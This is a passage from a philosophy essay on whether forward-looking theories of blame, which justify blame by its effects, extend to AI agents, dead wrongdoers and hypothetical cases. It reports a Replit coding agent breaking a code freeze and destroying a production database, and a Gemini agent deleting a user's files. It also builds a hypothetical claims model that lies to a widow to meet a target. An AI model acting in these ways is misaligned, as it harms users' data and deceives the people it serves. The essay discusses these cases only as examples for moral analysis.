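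This is a problem for the dominance argument as an answer to the overextension objection, which concerns whether something is fit to be blamed, not whether blaming it is wise. Suppose Replit could no longer modify its agent, perhaps because the only engineers who understood it had resigned. Reprimands might then be the best tool left, but the resignations would hardly make the agent a fit target of blame. Similarly, shutting the kitchen door works better than scolding the dog that steals chops, but the dog wouldn't become more blameworthy if the latch broke.

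A defender of the simple forward-looking theory can insist that "fit to be blamed" just means "worth blaming". This is consistent, but it means that the same agent could be a fit target for its users and not for its makers, and that it could stop being one when somebody released an update.

Developers can also learn from complaints what needs fixing, which the other tools can't identify for themselves. Chen and colleagues' agents could work only on faults for which somebody had already built tests, and breaking a code freeze was not among them. They propose that software might one day turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a test for it, and those examples could come from users like Lemkin.

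A calm bug report would carry the same information, but Lemkin's anger probably added urgency, since Digital Watch describes the separation of the databases as following a backlash. His posts named "@Replit", which could mean the agent or the company, and he told one audience that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". Masad, a competent adult who runs the business, was the one who answered. As far as anyone can tell, the blame that led to improvements was the blame that reached people. That supports the dominance argument, because Lemkin could blame the company, and doing so worked better than blaming the agent.

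The permission change also inconvenienced other customers. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepts that there are good reasons for having two databases but finds the arrangement "a little annoying" during fast development, and asks how to get the old one back. Others suggest workarounds, such as connecting the published app to the test database. A reprimand doesn't inconvenience every other customer or give them something to work around.

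### Blame in front of other people

Blame also affects onlookers. The essay in The Gradient discusses a hypothetical military robot that bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The essay argues that punishing the robot would help show the enemy that the army still takes their lives seriously. Quietly correcting the robot's software would prevent the next bombing just as well, but it wouldn't show the enemy that their lives matter to the army.

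People seem ready to apply moral standards to what a machine does. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story in which Jarvis, who looks after a farming company's potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants were told that Jarvis was an employee, others that it was a subcontracting firm, and others that it was a robot that makes its own decisions. Participants judged the act about equally wrong in all three cases, but their judgments depended substantially on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Publicly condemning a robot could therefore remind everyone who heard it that knowingly polluting groundwater is wrong.

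But the army could also apologise, compensate the families and publish what it had changed. The enemy would probably find this more convincing than the punishment of a robot, which is a small sacrifice for the army. Replit's other users likewise had more to learn from a clear account of the shared database than from seeing the agent confess to a catastrophe. The publicity also didn't prevent a similar accident elsewhere. Vanlightly describes coming across a case a few days later in which Google's Gemini agent deleted a user's files.

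The case for blame is stronger where nobody can foresee what a machine will need to learn. The essay in The Gradient argues that robots working among people will constantly meet situations their makers didn't anticipate, and that people cope with such situations partly by noticing when others criticise them. Stuart and Kneer likewise expect blame to be an important source of feedback for machines that deal with people in morally significant ways. A care robot that tells a visitor a patient's private news might learn more from the patient's reproach than from anything its makers had written in advance, and it would learn immediately.

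This shows that a machine should be able to learn from blame, but not that people should prefer blame to a request such as "Please don't tell visitors about my illness." Blame is seldom the best way to correct a machine, and may never be. But upset patients won't always choose the calmer words, and a robot that could learn only from courteous feedback would be badly designed.

### A pill that works better than blame

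The dominance argument relies on only one special feature of machines, which is that their developers can change them directly. If someone could change people in the same way, the argument would seem to apply to people too.

In a hypothetical case, a surgeon humiliates nurses in the operating theatre. Each time his colleagues tell him what this does to them, he improves for a week or two. The hospital's manager has a tasteless $5 pill that would permanently remove his urge to shout without affecting his surgery. If she slips it into his coffee, he will never humiliate anyone again. The pill costs less than another round of difficult meetings and works far better. If only good effects justify blame, and nobody has reason to use a tool when another is cheaper and more effective, she should put the pill in his coffee and his colleagues should stop blaming him.

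Nearly everyone would say that she shouldn't. A defender of the simple theory can agree, on the grounds that people would be afraid to drink the coffee, managers would start drugging staff who asked for better pay, and the pill might have undiscovered effects. These reasons would be decisive in any real hospital, but they all concern things that could go wrong. If we suppose that the pill is safe, that the manager will use it only once and that nobody will ever find out, most people still object, though the simple theory no longer gives them a reason to.

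One objection is that the surgeon has a right to decide what happens to his own mind. A forward-looking theorist can accept this right, but it doesn't follow from the idea that blame is good because it improves behaviour. The theorist might say that rights are also justified by their good effects, since people live better when they can count on them. The right would then hold only as long as it had those effects, and in the example it doesn't have them.

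Another objection is that the pill treats the surgeon as a problem to be managed, which is what Strawson calls the objective attitude. Blaming him at least gives him a chance to reply. He may have shouted because a nurse kept ignoring the swab count, in which case his colleagues have something to learn too, and the pill would have suppressed his complaint along with the shouting. The simple theory can count the lost information against the pill, but without some idea of respect it can't explain why he would be owed a hearing even if everyone knew he had nothing useful to say.

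Jefferson's richer theory handles the first pill better, because merely removing an urge wouldn't make the surgeon more sensitive to moral reasons. But the manager might have a second pill that made the surgeon notice the nurses' distress and care about it. If blame is justified only by developing that sensitivity, it is hard to see why the second pill wouldn't be better than blame. To rule it out, Jefferson too would have to say that how the surgeon comes to care matters apart from the result.

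Suppose instead that the surgeon asks for the pill himself. The objection about rights no longer applies, and the hospital can be confident that he won't shout again. Yet the nurses may still blame him for the past three years and want an apology. Similarly, a court may make a drunk driver fit a lock that stops his car from starting if there is alcohol on his breath. The lock is like a change to a coding agent's permissions. It may prevent the next accident more reliably than reproaching him would, but nobody tells the injured person's family that they no longer need to blame him.

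So if blaming people would still be appropriate when something else corrected them better, the reason must come from rights, respect or what the wrongdoer owes for the past, and the simple theory includes none of these. Rights alone don't explain why it is appropriate to blame the surgeon. A woman with advanced dementia who swears at her carers also has a right not to be drugged in secret for their convenience, but nobody should blame her for swearing. Unlike her, the surgeon can understand the complaint and answer it, but appealing to that difference adds a capacity condition, which the dominance argument was supposed to avoid.

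The essay in The Gradient holds that the ethical bar to punishing machines is lower, assuming that the robots it describes feel no pain and have no moral status. If that is true of a coding agent, changing its permissions or weights wrongs nobody, and its developers can choose whatever works best. The dominance argument then supports engineering for the agent but not for the surgeon, because of a difference in moral status that appears in none of the argument's four steps. If a future agent did have moral status, the fact that rewriting it was easier than talking to it would not be a good enough reason for its developers to rewrite it.

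## A retired AI model and a dead wrongdoer: whether capacity conditions leave the effects of blame any work

Campbell's second example against Schlick is blame of the dead. Historians constantly hold people responsible for events of the distant past, although nobody can now give those people a motive to behave better. If asking who is responsible only meant asking whom to reward or punish, the historians' judgments should be meaningless, and they plainly aren't.

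Campbell considered amending Schlick's view so that a man is responsible if reward or punishment could *in principle* improve his motives, whether or not anyone can apply them. Campbell didn't see how Schlick could accept this. Responsibility mattered to Schlick because it helps society to control future conduct, and society can't do that through motives nobody can reach.

### The same lie at two pension funds

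Harold, a clerk at a pension fund, is behind on his monthly target for closed claims. A widow writes to ask about her late husband's pension. Harold knows she is entitled to it, but he tells her she isn't and closes the file. He dies in March, and she discovers the lie in October.

At another fund, a language model that handles claims tells another widow the same lie for the same reason. In March the fund replaces it with a newer model and stores its weights on a disk in a cupboard. Suppose the old model met every capacity condition while it was in service, so it responded to reasons, understood that the lie was wrong, and could answer for what it said and be held to its answers.

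A retired model differs from a dead man because someone could run it again. It might then understand the widow's complaint and apologise, even with its weights unchanged. For the two cases to match, we also have to suppose that nobody will ever run or retrain it.

### The redundancy dilemma

Forward-looking theorists added capacity conditions to premise 1 of the overextension objection to exclude dogs and spam filters. The retired model raises the question of whether the effects of blame still matter once those conditions are in place.

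1. When it lied, the model had every capacity that a fit target of blame needs.
2. Blaming it now cannot improve it.
3. Either it is still a fit target of blame or it is not.
4. If it is, the capacities settle the matter, and the good effects of blaming it are idle.
5. If it is not, the capacities were not sufficient, and what is missing is that blame can modify it.
6. So either the good effects are idle, or modifiability is again deciding who is fit for blame, as it did when the theory let in dogs and spam filters.

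The same argument works with Harold in place of the model.

Step 6 is a little unfair to the theorist. Someone who requires both the capacities and modifiability can still exclude the dog, because it lacks the capacities. But this combined test may exclude too many people. It exempts Harold from blame because he is dead, and it would also exempt a living man whom no reproach could change.

Step 5 also moves too quickly in Harold's case, because a dead man has no capacities left. One could deny that he is still a fit target on the ground that he can't understand a complaint, without mentioning improvement. But suppose the widow had reached him an hour before he died, and he had understood her and been ashamed. He had practically no conduct left to improve, yet hardly anyone would say that he was already unfit for blame. If fitness depends on what a wrongdoer can do now, being able to take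 in the complaint seems to matter more than being able to do better next time. (Jefferson could answer that his shame was itself a moral improvement, however brief.)

### Justifying the rules by their effects

Vargas (2015), in *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, bases moral responsibility on the effects of taking part in the practice of holding people responsible. These effects justify the practice and its rules. The rules, rather than the effects of each act of blame, determine whom to blame.

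Similarly, a library charges fines because fines bring books back, but the librarian charges a particular reader because his book is late. He owes the money even if he will never borrow another book. Vargas likewise thinks indignation can be appropriate when it influences nobody, because the prevalence of such attitudes helps keep the whole system effective. Jefferson (2024), in *Blaming the dead*, quotes Jacob Barrett's description of the project as a "forward-looking justification of our backward-looking moral responsibility practices taken as a whole".

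This answers the dilemma directly. Harold is still to blame because he broke a rule that doesn't lapse when the liar dies. If the rules cover machines, the retired model is still to blame too. The effects of blame determined which rules to have, but they don't determine whether a particular individual is to blame.

A critic might ask why the rules shouldn't include an exception for the dead. The library can't exempt readers who are emigrating, because everyone with a late book would claim to be emigrating. But very few people would fake their own death to avoid blame, so if blaming the dead does no good, a practice justified by its effects should drop it. An exception for retired models would be easier to abuse, since a fund could avoid an embarrassing complaint by upgrading its software. That is a reason not to let retirement end the matter, but it is mostly a reason to keep blaming the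 fund.

### McGeer's gap

The two-level view is also open to McGeer's objection that the benefits of the practice could justify blaming someone who isn't a responsible agent, as when a nursery teacher makes an example of a one-year-old.

Jefferson illustrates the problem with Tommy, Smart's schoolboy whom no threat or promise can influence. Punishing him might still impress on his classmates the importance of hard work. Suppose the punishment lowers Tommy's well-being by 10 units and raises each classmate's by 1. The result is a net gain of 19 if he has 29 classmates, but a net loss of 2 if he has eight. If total benefit were all that mattered, whether the schoolmaster should punish Tommy would depend on the size of the class.

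Vargas could reply that he evaluates practices, not single punishments. But a general policy of making examples of boys like Tommy might also have good effects overall, if there were enough large classes. He can add that other moral principles, such as fairness, limit what the practice may do to people. Those principles would protect Tommy, but they don't come from the forward-looking part of the theory.

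McGeer's own solution is to tie responsible agency to what justifies the practice, and Jefferson defines a responsible agent similarly. Tommy can't develop moral agency by being held responsible, so he isn't a responsible agent. But since Jefferson also counts the effects on onlookers, the benefit to Tommy's classmates might still seem to justify blaming him.

She avoids that result, while still counting the effects on onlookers, by making responsible agency a necessary condition for blame. No benefit to others can justify blaming someone who lacks it. She also denies that people become more moral by blaming those who aren't responsible. Her example is a severely autistic, nonspeaking teenager who attacks his family under stress. Treating him as fully blameworthy would show a lack of compassion and a misunderstanding of what moral agency requires, so nobody would learn anything good from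 it.

This is convincing about the teenager but less so about Tommy, whose classmates may assume that he is merely lazy. That mistake could lead them to draw a useful lesson from his punishment. Jefferson admits that the question is empirical, so she has to rely mainly on the rule that nobody may blame Tommy whatever the benefits. She points out that someone can justify responsibility practices by their consequences and still recognise rights. That is consistent, but when blaming Tommy would be beneficial, his right rules it out, not the effects of blame.

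### What Jefferson says about the dead

In 2019, Jefferson held that the dead are, strictly speaking, no longer blameworthy, because nothing can influence them now. It is therefore a mistake to say that Harold deserves blame. We can still truly say that he was responsible and that he was blameworthy while he lived. We can also condemn the lie and hold that he would be a fit target of blame if he were alive.

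Jefferson's reasoning would also apply to the retired model. While the disk is intact and someone might run it, the model could in theory still be influenced. If a cleaner threw the disk away, the model could no longer be influenced and, oddly, would stop being blameworthy, although nothing about the lie would have changed. Jefferson could avoid this result by treating a model that nobody will run as already beyond influence, but the model's blameworthiness would then depend on whether the fund plans to run it again.

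Jefferson also suggested in 2019 that blaming the dead deters living people who care about their reputations. She later withdrew this as a rationale for the practice, partly because of the case of Edward Colston, a slave trader and philanthropist whose statue a crowd pushed into Bristol harbour in June 2020. Colston cared about his reputation and had wanted a yearly sermon in the cathedral on his birthday. But people can't easily predict what later centuries will condemn, and the crowd wasn't trying to discourage anyone from becoming a slave trader.

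Jefferson now thinks that such blame mainly tells the living which values the blamers stand for. This explains why people get angry about Colston but seldom about Aristotle, who defended slavery. The effects of the transatlantic slave trade continue, but nobody today suffers from those of slavery in ancient Greece. Telling the living about these values is also the benefit Vargas needs for his rules of blame to cover the dead.

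The explanation doesn't fit private blame as well. In David Lodge's novel *Thinks…*, Helen learns after her husband's death that he was repeatedly unfaithful. She wants him to know what he did to her, though it is too late, and she isn't trying to teach anyone about fidelity. Michael McKenna, who thinks of blame as a kind of conversation, says blaming the dead is fitting because of how we would respond to them if they were alive. Jefferson agrees that Helen's blame is fitting but thinks it can't achieve its main purpose, which is part of what makes the case tragic.

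The widow who dealt with the model may feel much as Helen does, since she corresponded with it and can easily imagine confronting it. But the fund can still give her most of what she is owed. Gogoshin's survey of the functions philosophers have claimed for blame includes Paulina Sliwa's proposal that blame communicates the new rights and duties a wrong creates, such as a duty to apologise. A complaint about the model could communicate that the fund owes her an explanation and the money. It would do so even if the model had never been a fit target of blame, so we can't infer from this benefit whether the model was one.

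In *Why We Blame the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Jefferson separates public condemnation from culpability more sharply. When students condemn the philosopher David Hume for his racism, she says, the blame isn't really about Hume, who has become a symbol, or about whether he was personally culpable given the standards of his time. In 2024 she was more cautious, and urged people who use the dead as symbols to make sure their judgments of culpable wrongdoing are well founded.

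The caution seems wise, because without it her view has an awkward consequence. The dead are not now blameworthy in her strict sense, and the benefit to the living justifies condemning them in public. That looks like the treatment she rules out for Tommy. The obvious reply is that Colston and Harold were once responsible agents who did wrong, whereas Tommy never was one. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on what Harold could understand when he lied, not on whether blame can improve him now.

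### Leaving out the effects

A critic of forward-looking accounts can accept that the effects of blame add nothing to its justification and leave them out. On this view, Harold is blameworthy because he lied to a widow and knew that it was wrong, and his death doesn't change that. If the model also understood that what it did was wrong, it is blameworthy too. The critic never accepted premise 1 of the overextension objection, so they don't have to explain why a dog can be modified but isn't blameworthy.

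However, the critic then has to explain why it is right to treat people harshly for what they did even if the harshness does no good. Forward-looking theories were meant to answer that question.

The critic also needn't think that blameworthiness lasts forever. In *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli argues that it diminishes as wrongdoers receive the moral harm they deserve, and that it may eventually cease, whether they are alive or long dead. Many philosophers think the dead can be harmed because people have interests that outlast them, such as an interest in their reputation. If the retired model has no such interests, it may be impossible to harm. On Fazeli's view, it would then remain as blameworthy as on the day it lied, however much time had passed.

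### A landlord and a judge

Two living people help to show where these answers differ. The first is a landlord who has kept his tenants' deposits for forty years. He can explain why this is wrong, and he is furious when a hotel keeps his. Tenants, magistrates and his daughter have all failed to change him, and we can suppose that nobody ever will. The second is a judge of great moral wisdom who once loses her temper with a clerk. She is immediately ashamed, and she has nothing left to learn from being blamed.

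The table gives each answer to the question of who is a fit target of blame.

| | Vargas | Jefferson | The critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harold, who is dead | Yes | He was, but no longer is | Yes |
| The retired model, if it had the capacities | Yes, if the rules cover machines | It was, but no longer is | Yes |
| The landlord | Yes | No, if being held responsible could never affect him | Yes |
| The judge | Yes | Yes, because Jefferson doubts that anyone is beyond help | Yes |
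| Tommy | No, though the benefits might still justify blaming him | No | No |

The landlord is the hardest case for Jefferson. She exempts people whom blame could never influence, though she thinks they are very rare. Her reason is that some people may be morally colour-blind, unable to grasp certain moral considerations, so appealing to those considerations is pointless. The landlord grasps the considerations and ignores them, so her definition exempts him even though her reason for the exemption doesn't apply. Vargas similarly objects that McGeer's account would require us to call blame a mistake in some cases where it seems apt.

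*Addressed Blame and Hostility* (De Mesel 2020) presents a puzzle of Bagley's that seems to support the exemption. Blame addressed to an offender demands that he recognise something. If sound deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to recognise it, hostility seems unnecessary. If it wouldn't, addressing him is futile. Bagley replies, following Bernard Williams, that what someone would conclude through sound deliberation may not be settled, and that blame can then help to settle it.

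In real life this is a good reason not to give up on the landlord, since his daughter can't know that her next attempt will fail. It doesn't help if we suppose that every attempt will fail, or in the case of Harold, who can no longer deliberate. Yet the landlord seems no less to blame than a man who keeps deposits for a year and then repents, and exempting the landlord would, if anything, reward him for holding out.

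The judge is an easier case. Vargas's rules can require her to apologise whether or not she has anything to learn, and the critic would say that she owes the clerk an apology because she shouted at him. Jefferson can appeal to the part of her definition about maintaining moral agency. The judge may stay wise partly because she lives among people who would object if she changed. The practice of blame would then help maintain her agency, even if no single reproach does. Jefferson can't give that answer for Harold or the retired model, because neither has any moral agency left to maintain.

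### Why these capacities and not others

Even if capacities decide every case, we can ask why these particular capacities matter and others, such as the ability to swim, do not. Forward-looking theorists have a natural explanation. If the point of blame is to make people more responsive to moral reasons by confronting them with reasons they neglected, its target must be able to recognise such reasons. Similarly, a country may require drivers to pass an eyesight test because the requirement prevents accidents, although the examiner only checks whether they can read a number plate.

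Queloz, in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame*, gives the effects of blame this explanatory role but no role in justifying it. He asks whether a society could have "bare blame", which everyone understood only as a tool for improving people. The person who blames might be able to blame in this way. A hypocrite who cared nothing for widows could still blame Harold because it would be useful if clerks stopped lying to widows.

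The difficulty is with the person being blamed, because blame usually makes someone more responsive to a moral reason only if he comes to think the blame is justified. While Harold is still indifferent to the widow, blaming him hasn't yet worked, so he can't regard it as justified by its success. Once he sees that her need was a reason not to lie, he also sees why he deserves the blame, and he no longer needs its usefulness to justify it.

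Queloz calls blame's function self-effacing, and he sets four conditions for a function to count as such. First, the practice must be useful. Second, the reasons that guide its participants must not depend on its usefulness. Third, the practice must be unable to serve its function unless such reasons guide them. Fourth, that inability must explain why such reasons guide them. Without the fourth condition, the function might have become hidden by accident, as it could if a religious movement took over a useful custom and gave it a new meaning.

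Queloz's account handles the difficult cases well. The moral reasons for blaming Harold and the landlord remain even though blame can't improve either of them, and there were never any such reasons for blaming Tommy. But his argument about bare blame shows only that people must *believe* blame is justified by something other than its usefulness. A placebo also tends to work better if the patient believes it contains a drug, but that doesn't show it contains one. Jefferson accepts that blame may work best when people aren't thinking about its effects, and still holds that the effects justify it. Queloz replies that this view alienates people from the practice. Once they are told that usefulness is the real justification, the moral reasons lose the authority that blame needs in order to work. He thinks his own account avoids the problem because learning what blame is good for gives people no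 cause to doubt their reasons for it.

Fairness, rather than the effects of blame, might also explain why a target needs moral understanding. Wallace would say that it is unfair to hold people to demands they can't grasp. The two explanations require much the same capacities, but they would differ if researchers found that blaming six-year-olds as severely as adults made a whole generation kinder. Someone who thinks that effects justify the rules would then have a reason to require less understanding, though perhaps not a decisive one. Someone who relies on fairness would have no such reason, and neither would Queloz, since the children would have understood no more than before when they did wrong.

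So if forward-looking blame is blame *justified* by its good effects, a view isn't forward-looking just because it uses those effects to explain blame. Queloz explains the practice by its effects but justifies it by looking back. Vargas's view is forward-looking, because he would change the rules if other rules had better effects. Jefferson's is more fully forward-looking, because she also uses effects to define who is responsible, and that is why she has more trouble with Harold and the landlord.

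On Vargas's view, the effects of blame would matter most where the rules are still unsettled, as they are for machines. Even if the retired model had every capacity that Harold had, we still wouldn't know whether blaming models by name would make pension funds more careful with widows or let their managers shift the blame.
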